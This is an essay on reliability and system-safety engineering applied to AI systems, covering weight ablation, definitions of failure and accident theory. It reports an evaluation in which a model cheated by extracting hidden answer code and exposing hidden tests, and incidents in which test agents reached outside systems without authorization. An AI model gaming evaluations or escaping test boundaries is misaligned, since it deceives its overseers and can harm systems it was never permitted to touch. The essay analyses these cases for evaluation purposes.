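Residual connections explain how information survives the loss of a layer, but not why later layers sometimes change what they do in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, the kind that moves information between tokens, another layer compensated. Most deletions affected only a few later layers. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Compensation therefore doesn't depend on dropout, though dropout may well help to make GPT-2 robust, as Lad and colleagues suspected.

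Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads, the smaller parts within a layer. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes and on a broad range of text. The repair was incomplete and varied a good deal from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected, so the final effect was larger than the original.

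One of the two mechanisms they describe is a rescaling step near the end of the network, which divides the numbers by their overall size. If removing a head makes that size smaller, the step amplifies what remains. The other is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of what a head contributes. When the head is removed, they have less to cancel. Neither mechanism works like the second guidance system in Carhart's missile, which could do the whole job alone. Some losses shrink before they reach the output, but that is not a good reason to assume that a network has a backup for every part.

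### Weights that a model cannot lose

In 2024 Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight could ruin a language model with billions of them. They called such weights super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models by setting the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified to zero. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. In OLMo-7B it went from 9.59 to 42,024, which is close to guessing for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

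The same damaged OLMo-7B still correctly answered 60.5% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a four-choice science test, compared with 73.3% before the damage and about 25% for random guessing. The model only has to assign the right choice a higher probability than the other three, which it can do even after losing the ability to write. A buyer who looked only at the test score would therefore have seen a modest decline. Whether the model has failed depends on what somebody wanted from it, as with Carhart's rocket motor.

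Subramanian and colleagues also tested five models for which they had no list of super weights. They zeroed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. It is safer to conclude only that large weights are not always critical, because those five models may have critical weights that a search by size didn't find.

Super weights matter because they produce outsized activations, which are far larger than their neighbours and appear in the same place whatever the input. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes for all 1,000 text samples. Residual connections carry these activations to later layers, which have learned to work with them. The same connections that protect a network against a missing middle layer therefore also make many layers depend on one early value.

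This can coexist with a lot of spare capacity. Subramanian and colleagues cite a finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that developers can remove 30 to 50% of a model's weights without retraining before performance collapses. But the usual method removes the smallest weights first, so it tends to spare the ones that produce large activations.

Suppose a network with billions of weights fails if it loses any one of nine critical weights but can tolerate losing the others. If 1% of all the weights are zeroed at random, the probability that all nine survive is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. The network would therefore seem robust in most experiments with random damage, although anyone who knew which weights were critical could ruin it by changing one of them. The product rule describes this network well enough, provided the analyst treats the nine critical weights as components in series and leaves out the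 rest.

### Flipped bits

The commenter who contrasted a flipped bit in a program with missing weights in a language model was comparing two different kinds of damage. Removing a weight sets it to zero, but a memory error can do more damage by making it much larger. In a common 16-bit format, ten bits hold the digits of a number and five hold its power of two. If a weight is 0.02, flipping the last digit bit changes it by less than 0.1%, while flipping the highest power bit multiplies it by 65,536, to about 1,311.

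An error like that could create an outsized activation where the network never had one in training. Rescaling would then make matters worse, because dividing everything by a much larger overall size shrinks all the other numbers. We can't work out from arithmetic alone how often this would spoil an output, since that depends on the weight's position and on the input. Even so, the fact that a network still works after its small weights are deleted is poor evidence that it would survive bit errors. The network also runs on ordinary software, which a flipped bit can crash however robust the weights are.

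### What tolerance of damage means in use

Weights don't wear out as bearings do. Each deployed copy of a model normally contains the same numbers as the original, and when a chatbot invents a court case, its weights are usually all intact. Experiments that delete layers are almost no help in predicting how often such errors will happen, but they are evidence against the fear that a network must be unreliable because it has billions of parts.

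The experiments bear more directly on compression, such as pruning, in which developers deliberately remove parts of a model to make it cheaper to run. *PIP* reports that its pruned models write text comparable in quality to the originals'. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), however, pruned models got stuck repeating themselves more often than unpruned ones, even after further training had restored some of their knowledge. The models continued Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens, and an output counted as repetitive if repeated segments made up most of it. The two results needn't conflict, since the methods and models differ, but a developer who tested a pruned model only on short answers could miss the repetition.

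Small average losses can also matter more in some places than in others. A model that agrees with the original on 95% of next tokens picks a different token about once in twenty. Most of these changes may be harmless, such as "large" for "big", but a changed digit in an account number would not be.

Tolerance for faults can also hide them. Pressman says that experienced researchers have all written several bugs that partly cancelled out, and discovered them only after the system had trained and worked. This is evidence of robustness, as he says, but it also means that a model's developers may not know that something is wrong with it. Unlike the Saturn I's lost engine, a bug that makes a model slightly worse at everything sets off no alarm, and the developers may never learn how good the model should have been.

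Finally, these experiments mostly measure how well a model predicts text or answers questions. A model could keep nearly all of that ability while losing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. To find out whether refusals are as robust as the model's other abilities, researchers would have to damage the network and then test whether it still refuses, using both hostile and ordinary prompts.

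## The case for keeping the method and redefining failure

Whether OLMo-7B had failed after losing a single weight depended on what someone wanted from it. Reliability researchers, who study deployed systems, see such cases as a reason to state the requirement precisely rather than abandon their methods. They argue that the calculations engineers developed for missiles and telephone exchanges still work for AI once someone defines failure.

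### What a reliability claim needs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operational envelope and evidence. If a vendor calls its bookkeeping agent 99% reliable, a buyer still has to ask what the vendor counted as a mistake, whose invoices the agent handled, and whether the vendor has changed the agent since the test.

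The new definition of failure covers both wrong results and unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as breaking a policy, leaking private data or acting without permission. The operating envelope states who will use the system, what inputs and tools it will get, and what attacks it should withstand. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it expires. If the company changes the model, a prompt or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects. A vendor that updates its model every month would therefore have to renew its claim every month.

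Yili Hong, one of the three, had earlier taken a narrower view. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) said in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a definition of reliability must specify failure, time and environment, and they looked for failures mainly in software errors and interruptions. They judged that 72 of the 126 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, which is drawn mostly from news reports, were related to reliability. The wider 2026 definition would presumably include some of the other 54.

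The 2021 paper also treated the training data as part of the environment, so an object that never appeared in training lies outside the intended operating conditions. This is a poor way to draw the boundary, because a self-driving car that hit such an object would not count as having failed. It is better to define the conditions by users, roads and weather, which a buyer can check without seeing the training data.

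Some reliability terms need new meanings when applied to AI systems. Stress, which for a bearing means heat and load, means a rephrased question, a document containing false information or a tool that stops responding. Repair may mean retraining the model or taking away a permission.

#### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels:

1. Technical component: a model makes a wrong prediction or invents a source, or a tool changes its data format.
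2. Operational loop: an agent picks the wrong tool, trusts an outdated note in its memory, or keeps retrying without limit.
3. Agentic conduct: an agent does something it had no authority to do.
4. Network and governance: several agents, or the organisation around them, lose information or spread mistakes, for example when one agent's summary leaves out the fact that the next agent needs.

One incident can involve all four kinds of failure. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that agents in security tests had reached real computer systems. In Pan and colleagues' analysis, an agent found a route to the outside network (a component failure), continued past the boundary of the test (a loop failure) and affected systems without authorization (a conduct failure), while the people running the test did not supervise it closely enough (a governance failure).

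The levels help an organisation decide who has to fix what, but they can't be used to count incidents, since an incident that appears at four levels is still one incident. The levels also aren't components, so multiplying four reliabilities wouldn't give the system's reliability. Assigning an incident to a level also takes judgement. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, which Pan and colleagues call mainly a component failure. One could equally blame whoever let the chatbot explain the fare rules without checking what it told people.

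### Right answers for wrong reasons, and declining to answer

Pan and colleagues define failure differently from most tests of AI models in two ways. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. They also count a system as successful if it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and declines to answer or passes the case to a person.

There is a good argument for judging a system's reasoning as well as its answers. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A teacher who looked only at the first answer would think the pupil understood fractions. An invalid method is a fault that will cause failures on other inputs, and a tester who reads the working can find it before those failures occur.

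But the ruling blurs the distinction that Avižienis and colleagues drew between an error and a failure. If the agent reasons badly and still delivers the right total, the customer has received the required service. Counting the bad reasoning as a failure also makes recovery harder to measure, because recovery means that an error never becomes a failure. And testers see only the reasoning a model writes down. Pan and colleagues accept that a model can produce a fluent explanation after the fact, so a model may reach an answer by sound means and still give an invalid explanation for it.

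The definition of failure makes a large difference over many steps. Suppose the steps are independent and an agent gets 90% of them right, but its reasoning is sound on only 90% of those. If only answers count, the product rule gives a 35% chance of getting ten steps right. If the reasoning must be sound too, each step succeeds 81% of the time and the chance falls to 12%. That 12% is the probability that an auditor who read the whole record would find nothing to object to, not the probability that the job ends well.

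The ruling therefore suits work in which the customer pays partly for the reasoning, such as a legal opinion, or in which the reasoning is the basis for approving an action. For a sum that anyone can check, it seems better to record bad reasoning as an error and use it to predict failures.

Counting abstention as a success is also reasonable up to a point. A clerk who is unsure about an invoice and asks the manager is doing the job properly. But if every referral counted as a success, a system that referred everything would be rated perfectly reliable but would be useless. Pan and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the system abstain appropriately and by measuring unnecessary interruptions separately, so describing the system takes more than one number.

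Suppose an agent receives 100 invoices, processes 70 correctly, gets 5 wrong and refers 25 to a clerk. Its success rate is 95% if referrals count as successes, 70% if they count as failures, and 93% if the tester excludes them. For a batch of ten independent invoices, the 95% rate gives a 60% chance that the agent gets none wrong, which is what a company worried about wrong payments needs to know. A company that wants to leave the agent running overnight needs to know the chance that it processes all ten correctly without help, which is 3% at the 70% rate.

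The researchers haven't applied this ruling consistently. Hong and colleagues count it as a failure when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, and Pan and colleagues do the same when they analyse vehicle data. But a car that hands control to its driver because it can't handle the situation has also referred the case to a person. Treating the car differently may be justified, because a clerk can look at an invoice later, while a driver may have only a second or two to react. If so, the definition of a successful referral should state how long the person has to respond.

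### Degrees of failure

Both rulings still sort every outcome into success or failure. People who think neural networks degrade gradually may object that the comparison with missiles fails here, but reliability theorists were making the same complaint in the 1970s. In *Multistate Reliability Models*, El-Neweihi (1980) called the two-state model "a gross oversimplification" for many real systems and surveyed the alternatives mathematicians had already developed. The theory of systems with several states is now a well-established branch of the field, according to Huseby (2025) in *Domination and multistate systems*.

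#### Performability

*On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems* (Meyer, 1980) proposed a measure that combines how well a system performs with how likely it is to keep performing. The work grew out of aircraft control computers that two laboratories were developing for NASA. If faults reduced their computing power, the computers could drop tasks, starting with the least critical, so a flight could end with the system only partly working.

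Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, uses a telephone network to explain the problem. The network's quality is the fraction of calls it connects in a busy period, and it fails if that fraction drops below an agreed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 95%, and the network connects 99.5% of calls when nothing is wrong but 96% on the one day in five when it has a fault. A reliability study would report no failures, and a performance study, which assumes working equipment, would report 99.5%. Neither would show that one call in 25 doesn't connect on days with a fault.

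Meyer's solution is to give a probability for every level of performance. If Y is the performance over the period and B is any set of levels, then

Perf(B) = P(Y is in B)

In the example, the probability of connecting at least 99% of calls is 0.8, and the probability of connecting at least 95% is 1. Ordinary reliability is the special case of Meyer's measure with only two levels of performance. Meyer left the value of each level out of the measure, so two customers can accept the same probabilities and disagree about how much a bad day matters to them.

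#### The product rule at each threshold

Performability describes the results of a whole system. Barlow and Wu's *Coherent Systems with Multi-State Components* (1978) shows how to derive such results from graded components. In their model, a system is as good as the worst component on its best path, where a path is a minimal set of components that can do the job together. A series system has only one path, which includes every component, so the system is as good as its worst component.

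Take an agent that works in stages, and give each stage's output a grade: 0 for unusable, 1 for usable and 2 for perfect. Write X₁ for the grade of stage 1, X₂ for the grade of stage 2, and so on. If the final result is as good as the worst stage, its grade is

Q = min(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

The smallest of a set of numbers is at least k exactly when every one of them is at least k. So Q reaches grade k only if all the stages do. If the stages are independent, the probabilities multiply:

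P(Q ≥ k) = P(X₁ ≥ k) × P(X₂ ≥ k) × … × P(Xₙ ≥ k)

This applies the product rule once for each threshold. The engineer chooses a threshold, counts a stage as working if it reaches that threshold, and does the two-state calculation. El-Neweihi shows that the same reduction to two states works for every system in Barlow and Wu's model, including those with parallel paths.

Suppose an agent reads invoices, sorts the expenses into categories and writes a summary. Each stage is perfect 90% of the time and at least usable 99% of the time. The result is then perfect 0.9³ of the time, or 73%, and at least usable 0.99³ of the time, or 97%. About 24% of results are usable but flawed, and 3% are unusable. The failure rate is therefore 27% if every flaw counts as a failure, nine times as high as if only unusable results count.

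Accepting flawed but usable work delays the effect of adding stages but doesn't remove it. With 50 such stages, fewer than 1% of results would be perfect and only 61% would be usable. AI systems may well fail by degrees, which is the argument for exempting them from the product rule, but in a series of independent stages, the chance of meeting any given standard still falls as the series grows.

The independence assumption matters less at the lower threshold. Depending on how the three stages are related, the chance of a perfect result could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, but the chance of a usable one would be between 97% and 99%. Dependence can't change the result much when there are only a few stages and each is very likely to reach the threshold.

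A system can also need all its components for one level of service but not for another. Huseby points out that a component may be irrelevant at one level and highly relevant at another. The Saturn I needed all eight engines for full thrust but only seven to keep flying. If each engine were independently 99% reliable, the rocket would have full thrust 92% of the time and at least seven working engines 99.7% of the time.

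#### When the result is better or worse than the worst stage

The threshold calculation depends on the result being exactly as good as the worst stage. El-Neweihi gives a looser rule, that a system is never worse than its worst component or better than its best. Even this rule requires that improving a component never harms the system, and that when all the components are at one level, the system is at that level too.

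Errors in AI work can break both conditions. Suppose a cost estimate is the product of three factors, one from each stage, and any figure within 5% of the truth is usable. If each factor is 4% too low, every stage is usable, but the final estimate is 11.5% too low and therefore unusable, even though the threshold calculation would count it as usable.

Suppose there are two stages, one 4% too low and the other 4% too high. The errors nearly cancel, so the final figure is within 0.2% of the truth. If a developer then fixes the stage that was too low, the result becomes 4% too high. Improving a component has made the system worse, which could also happen with the partly cancelling bugs that Pressman described.

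The total error depends on whether the errors at each stage point the same way. If three stages have independent random errors with a typical size of 2%, the typical total error is about 2% × √3, or 3.5%. If one model does all three stages and underestimates by 2% each time, the total is about 6%. For quantities like these, engineers can set a limit on the total error instead of grading each stage. Text is harder to treat this way, because when a summary leaves out a crucial date, no later stage can restore it without going back to the original document.

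### Definitions in standards and law

Current standards and laws differ on what counts as a failure. Suppose a hospital buys software for reading X-rays, and the software's specification covers only adults. A doctor uses it on a child, and it misses a fracture although every part works as designed.

Meyer defines failure as a change from proper to improper service, and proper service as service that meets the specification. By that definition, the software hasn't failed, because its specification doesn't cover children. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues don't excuse an inadequate specification, so they would call this a failure if the software should have covered children. For Pan and colleagues, a child's X-ray lies outside the envelope, so it doesn't count against the vendor's reliability figure. They might still call it a governance failure that nobody stopped the doctor from using the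 software.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST issued in 2023 for voluntary use, uses an international definition of reliability that is close to Carhart's from 1952. Organisations that follow the framework are expected to assign responsibility, understand the context of use, and measure and manage the risks, but each must decide what it requires of its system. A hospital that follows the framework could therefore classify the missed fracture as a failure or not, depending on the requirements it wrote down.

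ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a function's specification or performance falls short or because people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. For example, a camera with no defects might not pick out a white lorry against a bright sky, and an engineer who counted only broken parts would record no failure. The missed fracture is the same kind of problem, though the standard doesn't apply to hospitals.

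The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" to decide what companies must report to the authorities. It means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

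The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 interprets "indirectly" broadly enough to include a doctor harming a patient by acting on an AI system's wrong analysis of a medical image.

Under the Act, the missed fracture is a serious incident if the child suffers serious harm as a result. If a radiologist spots the fracture an hour later, the miss probably isn't a serious incident, even though the software made the same mistake. This is sensible for a reporting duty, since regulators couldn't read a report on every mistake, but it is a bad basis for estimating reliability. If one missed fracture in 50 leads to serious harm, a hospital whose software misses 100 fractures will report about two incidents, and another hospital with the same software might report none by luck.

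### How much the definition can change a measurement

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, whose results depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

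| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR found that horizons doubled every seven months for models up to early 2025, and at that rate the gap equals more than two and a half years of progress. The estimates come from the same runs of the same model and differ only in what counts as success.

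METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate is so wide. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks, based on other test scores and the long-term trend.

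METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, is the right one for a buyer. An agent that copies the expected answer has not done the work, and it won't find an answer to copy in the buyer's own files. This is also the best argument for including unacceptable methods in the definition of failure, as Pan and colleagues do. But when judging how dangerous a model could be, counting cheating as failure could understate the model's abilities, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

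The figure also depends on catching the cheating, because any run in which METR misses it can count as a success. METR searches for suspicious runs both automatically and manually, and several people review the runs it flags. A program can also pass every test and still be too badly written for a colleague to use. METR has found that, even without cheating, agents do substantially worse when reviewers judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

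### Systems with no complete specification

Each of these definitions requires someone to know what the system should do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that nobody will know this for the most capable AI systems. He spent about six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a solar probe. He was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged researchers to write hundreds of pages specifying behaviours and acceptable error rates.

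Byrnes's colleagues knew exactly what a sensor had to do. It had to report a quantity every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise, within a stated range of conditions. They modelled how the parts' tolerances would affect the whole sensor's performance, and they designed tests whose measurements they could compare with the model's predictions. If a measurement differed from the prediction, they learned that the model left something out, even if the part still worked.

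Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him a specification for a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. An AI like this would be valuable because it would do things that nobody had thought to specify. Byrnes still thinks the practices of high-reliability engineering are the minimum for any system that has to work the first time in a new situation, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to apply them to such an AI. He suggests that a specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions.

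Byrnes rejects the reply that people need only specify what the AI must not do. He argues that if the AI follows the letter of a list of prohibitions, it will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, a long list is no better than a single instruction not to do bad things, and nobody knows how to make an AI follow that instruction reliably either.

This seems too pessimistic about prohibitions that something other than the AI can enforce. A payment system can refuse any transfer to an account that a person hasn't approved, without interpreting the agent's intentions. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that engineers specify both the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions in which those outcomes become possible. If lightning would destroy a device, the design should prevent the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Pan and colleagues likewise want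 a separate mechanism, one the agent can't switch off, to check each action against its permissions. But somebody has to think of the unwanted outcome first, and an AI that invents new kinds of business may also cause new kinds of harm.

Another commenter points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots. These describe how a model should respond to questions about biological weapons, medical problems or its own consciousness, and they get longer as models become more capable. The commenter broadly agrees with Byrnes about future systems but thinks experience with these specifications explains why many people find his argument hard to accept.

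A third suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single response resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time, just as safer cars are worth having even though car makers can't solve every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes compares this kind of reliability to that of a car tested on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car might be 99.99% reliable there but hardly work at high speed in cold rain. He calls performance on the track "reliability" and the ability to cope with new conditions "robustness", and he thinks language models have much more reliability than robustness.

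In Pan and colleagues' terms, the reliability claim for Byrnes's car is valid, but only within a very small envelope. Both sides agree that the claim doesn't cover cold rain. They disagree about how much useful work fits within envelopes that people can specify and test. For software that enters invoices, most of the work probably fits. For an AI that runs a company for years without supervision, Byrnes has the better argument, because the company will keep facing conditions that nobody tested.

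Many jobs lie between these two. "Sort out the accounts" is not a specification, and an accountant might be unable to write a complete one, but could still judge whether the finished books were acceptable. If two accountants usually agreed, a company could count failures and estimate their rate without fully defining failure in advance. It couldn't calculate this rate from the parts, as Carhart did for missiles, because it wouldn't know what to require of each part. It would also learn about each kind of failure only after the agent had produced one. That is acceptable if the company can correct the books, but not if the agent has already sent the money abroad.

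## The case that accidents need no failed component

The product rule and its graded versions assume that a system works when all its parts do. Specialists in system safety, a branch of engineering that grew out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s, deny this. They study deployed systems, including the people and organisations in them, and argue that parts can all do what their designers asked and still cause an accident together. If so, grading the parts more finely won't help, because every part can get the top grade in a system that still has an accident.

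### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* gives the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident without a failed component. Engineers knew that the craft's legs would produce false signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers hadn't considered every way the two could interact.

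*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes a similar accident at an English chemical plant. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did so. But the reactor had just received its catalyst, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve. The low oil was arguably a fault, but the reactor overheated because the computer kept the cooling water low, as programmed.

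Leveson calls these component interaction accidents. Avižienis and colleagues would say the system failed because of a fault in its design, and Leveson also speaks of design errors. The disagreement is over whether engineers can find such errors by studying how often each part fails.

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let R be the probability that no component fails, which the product rule gives if the components are independent. Let a be the chance of an accident when no component fails, and b the chance when at least one does. Then

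P(accident) = a × R + b × (1 − R)

Suppose a system has ten independent components, each 99% reliable, so the chance that all of them work, R, is about 90%. Let a be the chance of an accident when every component works, and b the chance when at least one fails. If a is 2% and b is 5%, the overall chance of an accident is 2.3%, and making every component perfect would only reduce it to 2%. If a is 0.1% and b is 20%, the overall chance is 2%, and perfect components would reduce it to 0.1%. The two systems have nearly the same accident rate but need different remedies, and tests of individual components measure R but not a.

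### Safety as a control problem

Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which she defines as the absence of accidents (unplanned and unacceptable losses). A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbours. Conversely, an operator who ignores a procedure is unreliable, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong for the circumstances.

Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but it may do more damage when it ruptures, because the pressure is higher by then. An agent that stops whenever a supplier changes its bank details completes fewer payments than one that carries on, but is probably safer.

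In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem" (quoted in the blog post *System safety*, 2018). The engineer starts with constraints on how the system may behave, such as "the engines must not stop before the craft has landed", and works out how to enforce them. Component failures are still one of several ways control can break down.

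The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed 193 people, is a good example of poor control. The crewman who was supposed to close the bow doors was asleep, and the first officer had left the deck to keep the ship on schedule. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. Leveson argues that the people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable each decided sensibly on the information they had. The sleeping crewman can reasonably be counted as a failed component, but even if he had been more reliable, the captain would have had no way to check the doors.

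Leveson also objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, because investigators choose where the chain begins. In 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely. The manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and set out to stop handlers from forcing it. Almost two years later the same thing happened to a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The case is only partly evidence against conventional investigation, because after Windsor, federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design that the manufacturer didn't make.

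### Small failures that combine

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow identifies two properties that make a system prone to accidents. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators don't foresee. A chemical plant that heats one process with waste heat from another has more complex interactions than an assembly line. The other is tight coupling, which means the system has little slack. Steps follow one another in a fixed order, delays aren't possible, and substitutes are scarce. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

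Nuclear plants have both properties. At Three Mile Island in 1979, four failures coincided, three of which had happened before. Staff could easily have handled any of them separately. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators responded as they had been trained to, which made the accident worse. More than half the core melted. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because he thinks they are inevitable, though rare, in systems of this kind.

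Components did fail at Three Mile Island, so Perrow's claim is weaker than Leveson's. Perrow thinks dealing with failures one at a time cannot rule out an unforeseen combination of them. Cook (1998), a physician, agrees in *How Complex Systems Fail* that catastrophes need several failures. He adds that hospitals, power grids and transport systems always run with hidden flaws. Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will matter. The systems keep working because they have backups and because people constantly adapt. An investigator will therefore find flaws after an accident, but many of them were also present on days when nothing went wrong.

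Cook warns that new technology often replaces frequent small failures with rare large ones. A company that gives its bookkeeping to an AI agent might see typing mistakes disappear within a week. If the agent also introduced a kind of serious accident that happens on average once in ten years, the company would have a 90% chance of getting through the first year without one.

### Applying the theory to AI

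In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe takes seven lessons that Leveson drew from recurring problems with automation and applies them to AI in several fields. He argues that aviation and healthcare have built much of their practice around these lessons, while AI research and policy have yet to absorb them. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the same standpoint. If safety is a property of the whole system, as Dobbe holds, tests of a model alone can't show that a hospital using it is safe.

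This claim is stronger than the common one that AI failures usually start outside the model. Vardhan (2026) makes the common claim in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, but gives no counts. His examples, such as outdated data and requests sent to the wrong version of a model, are mostly failures of components other than the model. He even defines AI reliability as model quality multiplied by system integrity.

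Groups of agents are a better place to look for interaction accidents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents which are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organisation controls them all. They identify six ways such groups fail. For example, agents can misunderstand each other, reinforce each other's mistakes, or have conflicting goals.

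In one of their invented cases, a retailer has three agents. The first forecasts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The second orders enough stock to meet the surge at current prices. The third sees the same forecast and raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the stock arrives. Each agent does its job sensibly, and testing any one of them alone would find nothing wrong.

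Another case is less clear. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but can't yet take a full load. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation goes down again. Reid and colleagues attribute this to the agents' different meanings of "stable" and not to an error. But the second agent told the public something it had no evidence for, and a reasonable specification would have forbidden that. A third case is an ordinary component failure that spreads. An agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and three others act on the figure. These stories show how such accidents could happen, but not how often they do.

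Real incidents can mix the two kinds, as they did in 2026 when AI agents under test affected outside systems.

### The maintenance assistant

Pan and colleagues give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. To fill in some details, suppose the job is to replace a pump seal. The plant rerouted a pipe last year, so the technician must now close two valves instead of one.

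The technician asks how to replace the seal. The search tool has to find the document that best matches the question, and it returns the old procedure, which matches very well. The model has to turn that document into clear instructions, and it does so accurately. The technician has to follow those instructions, so he closes one valve and opens a pipe that is still under pressure. Nobody gave any of the three the job of checking that the procedure was still in force.

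Pan and colleagues are right to say only that no component *appears* to have failed in isolation. By their definition, a model that calls a document current without evidence has failed as a component, because its statement is unsupported. Whether this accident had a failed component therefore depends on what someone had required of the model.

The example violates the assumption that the engineer knows the required function in advance. The plant's specifications covered what each part should do but omitted a check that the whole job needed. The example also undermines the assumption that components are independent, because the technician is less likely to question an old procedure when the model presents it confidently. Finally, it violates the assumption, shared by the product rule and its graded versions, that the system works if every component does.

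Suppose each of the three does its own job 99% of the time. The product rule gives a 97% chance that the technician carries out the right procedure. If 5% of the procedures that the search tool returns are out of date and nobody notices, the actual chance is about 92%.

### The reply from reliability engineering

A reliability engineer can answer that the calculation left out a component. If "the procedure is in force" becomes a fourth item in the series, at 95%, the product rule also gives 92%. The rule can handle an interaction once somebody has thought of it. But ten components can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and no engineer can examine them all.

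Fault trees help narrow the search. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as "the technician opens a pipe under pressure", and works backwards through the combinations of conditions that could produce it. One branch would soon reach "the procedure is out of date and nobody checks". System safety engineers used fault trees early on, for the Minuteman missile, and Leveson objects specifically to trees that contain only component failures. Starting a tree for the *Herald* with "the ship sails with its doors open" would have led the analyst to ask how the captain could know they were open.

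Ordinary failures may also matter more in practice. Perrow himself says that component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents, and he doesn't count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the *Challenger* disaster as system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. Commercial aviation has done well by assigning each component a reliability target. Leveson attributes part of that success to aircraft designs that change slowly, which lets engineers learn from past accidents. Aviation's record is therefore less reassuring for AI, where a vendor may replace the model several times a year.

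The most serious weakness of the systems theories is that they are hard to test. Leveson prefers qualitative analysis because, she argues, engineers seldom have numbers early in a design, when changes are cheapest. According to Perrow's theory, accidents are inevitable but rare, so a plant that runs safely for thirty years doesn't contradict it. Perrow complains that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident without looking at plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The same complaint applies to anyone who explains an accident by complexity after the event.

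But the theory can be tested. Perrow cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported the theory. A similar study of AI would have to score many deployed systems on both properties, including systems that had no accidents, and then compare their accident records.

### What an engineer would do with the assistant

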